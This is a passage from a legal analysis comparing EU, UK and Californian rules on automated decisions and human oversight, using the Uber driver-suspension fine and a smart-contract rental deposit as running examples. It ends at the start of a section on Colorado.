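The largest penalty so far under Article 22 came from a complaint about drivers' accounts. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation, and the CNIL cooperated (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data to the United States.

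On 17 August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber another €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the authority found, sometimes removed them permanently. No person took part in any of these decisions, and the drivers immediately lost their income from the platform. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the cases should have been "looked at first by a human being". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

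Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could challenge a suspension (Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That figure covers only one year out of about four and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, overstates the fine per affected driver.

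The authority based the amount on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is 1.85% of that turnover, and the maximum is 4%, or roughly €1.78 billion. Uber has appealed this fine and the two earlier ones. The outcome is hard to predict. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge.

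If a court accepts that people made all the permanent decisions, the case will depend on the temporary ones. Uber could argue that a short suspension isn't significant enough for Article 22, and a lower court in Amsterdam accepted that argument in 2021 about a temporary block. The argument seems weak for a driver who needs each week's fares to pay the rent. Much should depend on how long the suspensions lasted and how quickly a driver could reach someone able to lift them.

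None of the €825 million will go to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Drivers will have more specific protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive once member states put it into national law.

### What would count as a proper human check?

Companies reading the Uber decision will want to know what kind of human check would satisfy the regulator. The Dutch authority had started to answer this in March 2025, when it opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention. Its draft requires an assessor to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case calls for it. The second requirement is harder to meet. A company can easily write the authority into a job description, but if its assessors have agreed with the software 10,000 times in a row, either the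 software is extremely accurate or the assessors aren't checking its decisions.

In April 2026, the authority opened another consultation, on the right to an explanation. The 31-page draft covers how explaining a system in general differs from explaining one person's result, and how far trade secrets can limit what a company discloses. Both issues come from the Dun & Bradstreet case, and companies need more practical detail on them than a judgment can give.

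### Does the ban reach the deposit?

The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so Article 22 would not help a business that had rented the flat as an office. For an individual tenant, the sensor's readings and the payment record are personal data, because the landlord can link them to the name on the lease. Losing €1,200 that the tenant may be entitled to keep under the lease is a legal effect, much like the deductions from the Ola drivers' pay.

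The decision is still automated even though the landlord and tenant agreed to the code in advance. The landlord might argue that the two of them made the decision when they agreed to the code, which merely carried it out. But they agreed only on a rule, and the sensor and the code later determined whether this tenant's bathroom was damaged. A bank's managers also write its lending rules in advance, and an automatic refusal under those rules is still understood to fall within Article 22.

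The duties under Article 22 fall on the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. If a letting agency chose the sensor, the threshold and the contract, the agency is the controller, perhaps jointly with the landlord. A private landlord who set everything up alone would probably be one too, since the GDPR's exemption for household activities is unlikely to cover letting a flat for money. The validators who process Ethereum's transactions are unlikely to be controllers, because they have no say in what happens to this deposit.

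The oracle's operator is a harder case. An operator who only passes on the moisture reading makes no judgement about the tenant. But if the operator runs a model that classifies photographs as "damage" or "no damage", the contract relies entirely on that result, and only the operator can explain it. The operator is then in a position close to SCHUFA's and may be making an automated decision of its own.

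Whoever leaves the decision to the software has to justify doing so. Consent is a weak basis if the tenant had to accept the smart contract to get the flat. No general EU law authorises such payouts, although a country could pass one for deposits, with safeguards. The remaining justification is that the automated decision is necessary for the contract. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority took the view that a smart contract's automated decision can be necessary because automatic performance is essential to what the parties agreed.

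That reasoning is too permissive for a deposit, because it would let the stronger party make automation necessary simply by writing it into the contract. A deposit exists to give the landlord security against damage, and landlords have long checked for damage by inspecting the property themselves. An inspection might delay the payment by a week, but the money would be safe in the smart contract during that time. The argument is stronger where speed is part of the service, as with a loan that software must close out within seconds if the collateral loses value.

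The safeguards apply even if the exception holds, and the French guidance is firmer about them. The tenant must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome even after the contract has executed, regardless of what the blockchain has recorded. Since nobody can reverse the payment, intervening after it has to involve a second payment. The agency could authorise an employee to inspect the wall and refund €1,200 from the agency's account, and then recover the money from the landlord. It would be simpler for the code to hold the payment for two weeks after the sensor's report, so that the employee could act before the money moved. Giving the tenant an email address would not satisfy Article 22 if the person who answers can only say that the transaction is final.

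If the agency refuses, the tenant can complain to the data protection authority for free, but the authority cannot award damages. To get damages, the tenant has to sue and show that the breach caused the loss. If an inspector would have found real damage that would cost €1,200 to repair, the missing human review caused the tenant no loss. A claim under the lease may well be easier, because the tenant would not have to prove anything about automated processing.

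### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them, and the three current exceptions would become the conditions. The contract condition would apply even if the organisation could have made the decision another way.

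Replacing the right with a list of conditions may have limited effect, because automated decisions would still be unlawful unless one of the conditions held, which is how the Court already reads the article. The addition to the contract condition would make more difference. At present, the tenant's best argument is that a person could have inspected the wall. Under the Commission's text, that fact would no longer prevent the landlord from relying on the contract condition.

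There is a reasonable case for the amendment. A person could in theory make almost any decision that software makes, so on the strictest reading the contract exception would hardly ever apply, and an online lender with thousands of applications a day could not be sure whether it was allowed to automate its decisions. The safeguards would also remain, so a refused borrower could still ask for a human to review the decision. But many people who would now get a human check before the decision would instead get a review afterwards, and only if they knew about it and had the energy to ask. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the rewording in a joint opinion in February 2026 because they were concerned that it could weaken the existing protection.

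As PPC Land remarks, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different under the proposed text, but only at one step. Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automatic suspensions to perform its contracts with drivers. It would still have had to offer human intervention and tell drivers about the automation, and the authority found that it had not told them enough.

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, seems to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22 early. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed their apparent removal from a Council compromise text.

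The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) lists a change to Article 22 of the GDPR, so the Council probably kept the current article, although a summary can leave out a small amendment. The changes they list include a new provision on pseudonymised data, a longer deadline for reporting data breaches and easier handling of excessive requests. The public dispute was about other issues. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and Germany mainly wanted better protection of trade secrets and lighter rules for small businesses.

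The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October and expects to do so in February 2027. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), relying on the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, that the centre-left has tried to keep the present ones, and that far-right groups increasingly oppose the package. Parliament could still take up the Commission's version of Article 22, and would then have to negotiate over it with the Council. Until they agree on a change, the 2018 text remains in force in the EU. The UK inherited the same article but has already replaced it.

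## What do the AI Act and EU platform laws require of human overseers?

While the GDPR limits what an organisation may leave to software, the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the software itself, much as older EU laws regulate lifts and toys. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. One of these duties, in Article 14, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is running. The EU postponed Article 14 in July 2026, so companies do not have to comply with it yet. Two narrower laws, the Digital Services Act and the Platform Work Directive, let individuals ask for a review when a platform acts against them.

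The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which markets an AI system it has developed or had developed, and the deployer, which uses the system. If a ride-hailing platform buys a fraud detector from a software company, the software company is the provider and the platform is the deployer. If the platform builds its own detector, it is both provider and deployer.

### Is a smart contract an AI system?

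An ordinary smart contract probably isn't an AI system under the AI Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may keep learning after its release, but it doesn't have to.

The deposit contract meets most of this definition. It runs on computers, acts without human intervention when the sensor reports damage, and its output moves €1,200, but it does not infer anything. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and "pay the landlord if moisture exceeds 70%" is such a rule. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025),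 which do not bind the courts, exclude database filters and ordinary spreadsheets for the same reason.

Complicated rules are harder to classify. Recital 12 includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among AI techniques, and the Commission's example is an early medical expert system that derives a diagnosis from doctors' encoded knowledge. People wrote all of that system's rules too, but it seems to differ because it combines them to reach conclusions that nobody spelled out in advance. A deposit contract that combined rules about ventilation, the age of the paint and the season in this way might qualify as AI, but a long list of if-then statements probably would not.

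Suppose the landlord replaces the moisture sensor with a camera and a trained image classifier. The smart contract still only follows its rule, but the classifier that triggers it is an AI system, since the European Commission gives image classifiers trained on labelled pictures as an example of AI. This is so even though the classifier only assesses a photograph, because in the Commission's view a recommendation becomes a decision once something applies it automatically.

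The AI Act's definition of an AI system leaves out some software that has done great harm. Michigan's MiDAS and South Africa's bank check seem to have applied fixed rules, so the Act probably wouldn't cover either. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't exclude software that applies fixed rules.

### Which AI systems are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services and the administration of justice. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Annex III list is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it.

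Judging damage to a rented flat is not on the list of high-risk uses. The nearest entry covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, but the Commission's draft excludes tools that only value a borrower's collateral. By analogy, a classifier that assesses only the wall, not whether the tenant pays bills, is also excluded. The high-risk rules therefore don't help our tenant, whether a sensor or a classifier judged the bathroom.

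That could change if the agency used the results for something else. Under the draft, a credit score is high-risk if it is meant to determine access to housing, so a score that combined damage reports with payment history to determine whom other landlords should accept would probably be covered. An AI tool that helped a judge or a binding arbitrator assess the evidence about the wall would also be covered.

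A driver is more likely to be protected, because Annex III includes AI used to set the terms of a working relationship or end it, to allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour, or to monitor performance. This also covers self-employed people. The European Commission treats the permanent suspension of a platform account as equivalent to dismissal and says long or frequent suspensions may have similar effects.

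One of its examples is an online tutoring platform that combines student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into a score. A tutor whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks loses access for a month, and the platform closes the account if the low ratings persist. The draft presents this as a high-risk AI system. But if the score is only a weighted average with weights that a manager chose, the Commission's own guidelines on the definition of AI suggest that it isn't AI. The tutor loses access either way, and somebody still needs to check the decision. A platform with a simple formula therefore has an incentive to keep it simple, which may help tutors because they can check the arithmetic.

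Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human who approves each result, because classification depends on the system's purpose. By contrast, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the ban in Article 22. AI is exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already finished. For example, software that only reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end is exempt. A system that profiles people is never exempt, and a fraud detector that evaluates individual drivers' behaviour would ordinarily do that.

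The draft is not binding either, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so some of these examples may change (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*).

### What must the overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still has the original wording. The article lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a ride-hailing platform uses a trained model to detect fraud, and the model suspends drivers who appear to take needless detours.

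The overseer must first understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for faults. For example, the overseer needs to know if the model has no data on road closures, so that when a bridge closes and suspensions triple overnight, they can guess the reason and check it. The overseer also needs documentation from the provider and a display of the total number of suspensions, since someone who sees one file at a time may never notice the jump.

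The second ability is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This requirement is unusual in a product law because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. The provider could print a warning on every screen, which costs almost nothing, but people soon stop reading such warnings. It could also show the overseer the route before the model's output, so that the overseer forms an opinion first. Both might count as enabling awareness, but the Act doesn't specify how much is enough.

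Third, the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose a fraud score of 90 means that the model rates a trip as more suspicious than 90% of all trips. An overseer might misread it as a 90% chance of fraud. If only 1% of trips are fraudulent, at least nine in ten of the trips scoring above 90 are honest, even if every fraudulent trip is among them. An overseer who misreads the score will confirm many wrong suspensions in good faith.

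Fourth, the overseer must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This ability matters most to a wrongly suspended driver. The software has to include a way to restore the account, and the platform has to let the overseer use it without first getting approval from several managers.

The last ability is to intervene or to halt the system with a "stop" button or similar, and the system must stop in a safe state. What counts as safe depends on the task. Halting the fraud model prevents new suspensions but leaves already suspended drivers without work, so someone would have to deal with their suspensions separately. For a system that pays out deposits, a safe state would presumably be one in which the money has not yet been paid out.

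Article 14 requires human approval of each result before it takes effect only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although police, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt where EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

### Who has to supply the overseer?

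The provider builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer, not the provider, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties for deployers. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where they control them, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. They must also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, and employers must inform staff and their representatives before introducing a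 high-risk system at work.

This division makes sense in principle, since the provider knows the model and the deployer knows the workplace, but it suits automation bias less well. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Suppose the platform expects each employee to process 150 suspensions an hour, which leaves 24 seconds for each. The provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias but can't change that target. A regulator could reply that an employee with 24 seconds lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires the deployer to give. That reading seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on how the word "support" is interpreted.

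Enforcement will also need a test for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set clear standards for effective oversight or for how well an overseer must understand a system's limits. A checklist could establish that the stop button exists and that staff attended a course. To find out whether staff catch mistakes, someone would have to plant known errors among the real cases, count how many the staff correct, and decide what share is good enough.

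Providers that follow an officially recognised European standard can presume they comply with the requirements it covers. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public consultation. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

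### When do these duties start?

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Annex III systems. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated it from the rest of the Commission's package, including the proposed changes to the GDPR, so that it would take effect before that August date.

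Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as managing workers, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I from 2 August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives both dates in its marked-up text.

The high-risk rules apply to a system that was already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A fraud detector that a platform introduces in 2026 and leaves largely unchanged might therefore never have to meet Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Few companies leave a fraud model unchanged for years, which limits the exception for older systems, but the exception still gives companies a reason to describe each update as minor.

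### The right to an explanation

Regulators enforce the duties that Articles 14 and 26 set for companies, while Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on an Annex III system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

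The right doesn't cover AI in critical infrastructure or in the products listed in Annex I. EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. It also doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision, so a driver who learns that the model misclassified a detour still needs some other law to get the account back.

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR's right to an explanation and covers only high-risk systems. The second point is hard to dispute. In the *Yettel* case, for example, the Sofia court asked about the AI Act's right to an explanation, but the case concerned a telephone bill, which does not match any of the high-risk uses in Annex III.

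The first point is weaker because the two rights apply to different decisions. The GDPR's right to information about the logic involved mainly concerns decisions covered by Article 22, which software makes alone. Article 86 requires only that the deployer based its decision on the AI's output. If a loan officer reads an AI-generated credit score, weighs it against other evidence and refuses the loan, the human involvement may take the case outside Article 22, but the applicant could still use Article 86 to ask how much the score counted. Many organisations keep a person in the process, so this may be the more common situation.

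It isn't clear whether the right in Article 86 exists yet. The July amendment postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, including the provision that makes the Annex III systems high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But a company could argue that there are no high-risk systems for it to apply to until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the annex already lists them. The company's argument is probably better, because Article 86 refers to "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", not to any listed system.

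### Does it matter whether a person took part?

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR require different things. They compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. A deposit contract has a gate if it pays only once an inspector signs, and a switch if it pays after two weeks unless the inspector objects. If the inspector is on holiday, the first contract holds the money and the second pays it out.

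Baum and Laux say that Article 22, as worded, concerns whether a human was present in the chain of decision, and that someone who approves everything without looking could satisfy it. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which that person does not provide. They conclude that a well-designed switch may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to call for.

The Michigan case offers some support for this. Many of the fraud findings were wrong even where staff had taken part, and an overseer with the power to stop the system could have done so after checking a small sample of findings.

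However, the contrast is weaker in practice than on paper. Regulators and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal already refuse to count token human involvement under Article 22. Someone who rubber-stamps suspensions now risks failing both tests. Article 14 is also harder to separate from human approval than the theory suggests. Its warning about automation bias is aimed particularly at systems that make recommendations to a human decision-maker, and its two-person rule requires people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they warn that someone who helps to run a process may lack the distance to oversee it.

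The more important difference is who benefits. Suppose a platform's model suspends 10,000 drivers a month, 10% of them wrongly, and an overseer carefully examines a random 200. The sample will contain about 20 mistakes, which should be enough to show the model is faulty. The other roughly 980 wrongly suspended drivers get their accounts back only if the overseer reopens the remaining cases or if they can complain themselves. If the model is nearly perfect but confuses one driver with another of the same name, the sample has only a 2% chance of including that driver's file.

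Oversight of the whole system is better than individual review at finding common errors, but worse at finding rare ones. Article 22 of the GDPR is therefore still needed even when oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is effective. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so a platform that fully complies with Article 14 can still break Article 22 if its model suspends drivers by itself.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

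The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It regulates services that carry or store other people's information, such as social networks, marketplaces and holiday-rental sites. A platform may let software make the first decision to remove a post or close an account, but the rules on human involvement apply when the user complains.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a service to give users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content, payments or account because it considers what they posted illegal or against its terms. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, whether the service used automated means, and how to challenge the decision, so a marketplace can't just tell a seller that a listing "violated our policies".

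Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This combines the two ideas that Baum and Laux separate, since staff must supervise the process and software may not settle a complaint alone. The Act doesn't say how much work a person must do on each file, so staff could rubber-stamp the software's decisions here too. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.

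A user who loses can go to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Under Article 21, the body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes, and it must charge the user little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The platform has to take part in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding solution. The user may go to court at any stage.

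This arrangement works well for small disputes because the user gets an outside opinion without paying a lawyer. Its weakness is that a platform can ignore a decision against it. Small platforms, with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets, are generally exempt from the complaint and settlement rules.

The Digital Services Act probably doesn't help ride-hailing drivers either, because it covers only intermediaries. In 2017, the Court of Justice held that Uber's service connecting passengers with non-professional drivers was a transport service and not merely an online intermediary. The Act doesn't help our tenant either, because paying out a deposit doesn't restrict something the tenant posted.

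### Suspensions under the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, mainly concerns drivers. It covers digital labour platforms that organise people's paid work and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. Its rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees. They also apply to software that only supports a decision, and to software that isn't AI, such as a program that applies a simple rule about star ratings.

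Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. This goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the directive expressly covers suspensions of any length. A platform that wants to block a suspected fraudster in the middle of the night will need a person available to make the decision.

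The same article requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect the people who work through it. The platform must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override the software. Those staff are protected from dismissal and other penalties for doing their job. This protection is valuable because employees who fear for their jobs will rarely overrule the company's software.

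Under Article 11, a driver can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for completed work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The driver can ask for a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. The deadline matters to drivers who live on each week's fares, but two weeks is still a long time to go without income.

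The reviewer works for the platform, so this human review is not recourse to a court. The directive separately requires states to provide access to effective and impartial dispute resolution and a right to redress. Article 11 excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 regulation on online intermediaries, which has its own complaint rules. Platforms may dispute who falls into that group.

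Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The Commission usually sends its first warning letters to late governments about two months after such a deadline, so a reliable official list of the states that missed it is unlikely before early 2027. A directive binds states, so a driver in a late state can't ordinarily enforce it directly against a private platform. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the driver may have a claim against the state for the loss the delay caused. Until the national law takes effect, Article 22 remains the driver's main protection against suspension by software alone.

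### The EU rules compared

The tenant has the weakest position of those considered here. Neither the platform laws nor the AI Act's high-risk rules cover the deposit, and only Article 22 gives the tenant a right to have a person look at the wall.

| Rule | Who holds the right or duty | When it applies | What the person must be able to do | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Right of the individual against the controller | Now, to significant decisions by software alone | Consider the relevant data and change the decision | Human intervention, complaint to the regulator, court, compensation |
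| AI Act, Article 14 | Duty of the provider | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Understand, stay alert to bias, interpret, override, stop | Action by the regulator |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Duty of the deployer | Same dates | Oversee the system with competence, training, authority and support | Action by the regulator |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Right of the individual against the deployer | Start date disputable; most Annex III systems | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | An explanation, but no new decision |
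| Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Right of the user against the platform | Now, to restrictions on content, payments or accounts | Supervise complaints, which software may not decide alone | Reversal, non-binding outside ruling, court |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Right of the platform worker against the platform | Under national law, due by 2 December 2026 | Take the decision to suspend or terminate; override the software | Written reasons, reply within two weeks, correction or compensation |

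## How do British and American laws define human review?

The UK, California and Colorado have their own rules for decisions that software makes about people. All three usually let an organisation leave a decision to software if it tells people and gives them a way to object, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR starts from a general ban. The laws differ over which decisions qualify and what a human reviewer has to do. The UK's rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, and the American rules apply from 1 January 2027. To compare them, suppose that the flat with the moisture sensor is in London, Los Angeles or Denver.

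### The UK's replacement for Article 22

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR in domestic law as the UK GDPR. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under the old text, an organisation needed one of three justifications before software could make a significant decision alone. Now it needs a special justification only if the decision uses sensitive data. For other decisions, an ordinary legal ground for using personal data is enough, so a letting agency, for example, no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the lease. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* reports that the regulator calls this a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

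Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about the decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The rule for sensitive data is closer to the old one. Software may alone make a decision that rests even partly on such data only if either the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or if the use serves a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the agency's software takes into account that the tenant runs a humidifier because of a lung condition, the agency would probably need the tenant's explicit consent, because paying out deposits automatically is unlikely to serve a substantial public interest.

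Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count. A future government could therefore loosen or tighten the test without passing another Act.

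The same section sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could have stepped in but never looked at the file would meet that standard, whereas a letting agent who did the same would probably not have been meaningfully involved.

### What the regulator's draft would require

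The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. The guidance was still not final in mid-November. The Information Commission, which took over from the ICO on 30 September, listed it as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. The old guidance remains available until the new version is ready, and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow.

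According to the draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), a reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. They should review every decision before the organisation applies it. Designing the software doesn't count as human review, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Spot checks are useful for finding a faulty model, but they don't count either, because the unchecked decisions would still be solely automated.

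The London tenant's main difficulty is with another part of the draft, which covers what counts as a "decision". In the ICO's view, a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, "not just applying a rule that a human has already set". If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to take and its till rejects the others, a human made the decision. But a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history and payment behaviour to decide whether they may rent a property is making a decision about that person.

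The landlord would argue that "pay me if moisture exceeds 70%" is like the rule about cards. If that is right, the code has made no decision, and the tenant has none of the four safeguards. The tenant could point to another ICO example with a rule about as simple as the moisture test, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as a decision with meaningful human involvement, which suggests that the decision would be automated if the system issued the warning itself.

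I think the tenant has the better argument, because the sensor's report determines whether this tenant owes €1,200, whereas the rule about cards establishes nothing about the customer. But the landlord could still win on the draft's wording. If a trained image classifier assessed the wall instead, the landlord would find it much harder to deny that the system was evaluating something, so the tenant may have fewer rights when the program is cruder, as under the AI Act.

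If the new articles apply, the tenant can send the agency evidence about the shower and insist that a person consider it. If the agency refuses, the tenant can complain to the regulator or sue for compensation under the UK GDPR.

### California: opt out, or appeal to a person

California's rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Under the agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business avoids that description only if a human reviewer passes three tests. The reviewer must:

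- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The agency's earlier *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would also have covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The final rules leave this out, so a business that has a genuine reviewer for each decision is exempt, however much the software influences the reviewer.

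A business that uses such technology for a "significant decision" must notify people beforehand and let them opt out. If someone opts out before processing begins, the business may not process their information with that technology. If they opt out later, it must stop within 15 business days. It may not retaliate against them for opting out.

A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. This reviewer must pass much the same tests and must also consider any information the person sends to support the appeal. An appeal like South Africa's, which excluded new evidence, wouldn't qualify. The business chooses whether to offer the opt-out or the appeal, so it can keep using its software for everyone and reconsider only the results that people appeal. An appeal would be more useful to someone in our tenant's position, because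 opting out after the money has moved doesn't bring it back. Two narrower exceptions apply to hiring or admissions and to allocating work or pay, provided that the technology works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

People can also ask how the technology reached its result. The business must explain the technology's purpose and logic and how it used the output. It may leave out trade secrets, whereas an EU company cannot decide on its own to withhold them.

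The deposit contract would probably count as automated decision-making technology in California, because the definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the program is. Even a calculator is exempt only if it doesn't replace human decision-making. But the tenant would also have to show that keeping the deposit is a significant decision, meaning one that results in "the provision or denial" of housing, financial services, education, work or healthcare. Keeping a deposit at the end of a tenancy doesn't deny anyone a home. Financial services include "transmitting or exchanging funds", and the tenant could argue that the code does this, but the phrase seems to cover whether a customer gets a payment service, not who wins a dispute over money. I expect the tenant would lose on this point.

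The result would be different if the agency passed the damage report to a screening system that refused the tenant another flat, or if the code locked the tenant out. The rules also protect drivers better than the tenant, because they expressly cover suspension and termination, including for independent contractors. But a landlord with one flat would be too small for California's privacy law to apply. Even where the law applies, people can generally sue only over data breaches, so the usual remedy is a complaint to the state's privacy agency.

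### Colorado: notice, correction and review

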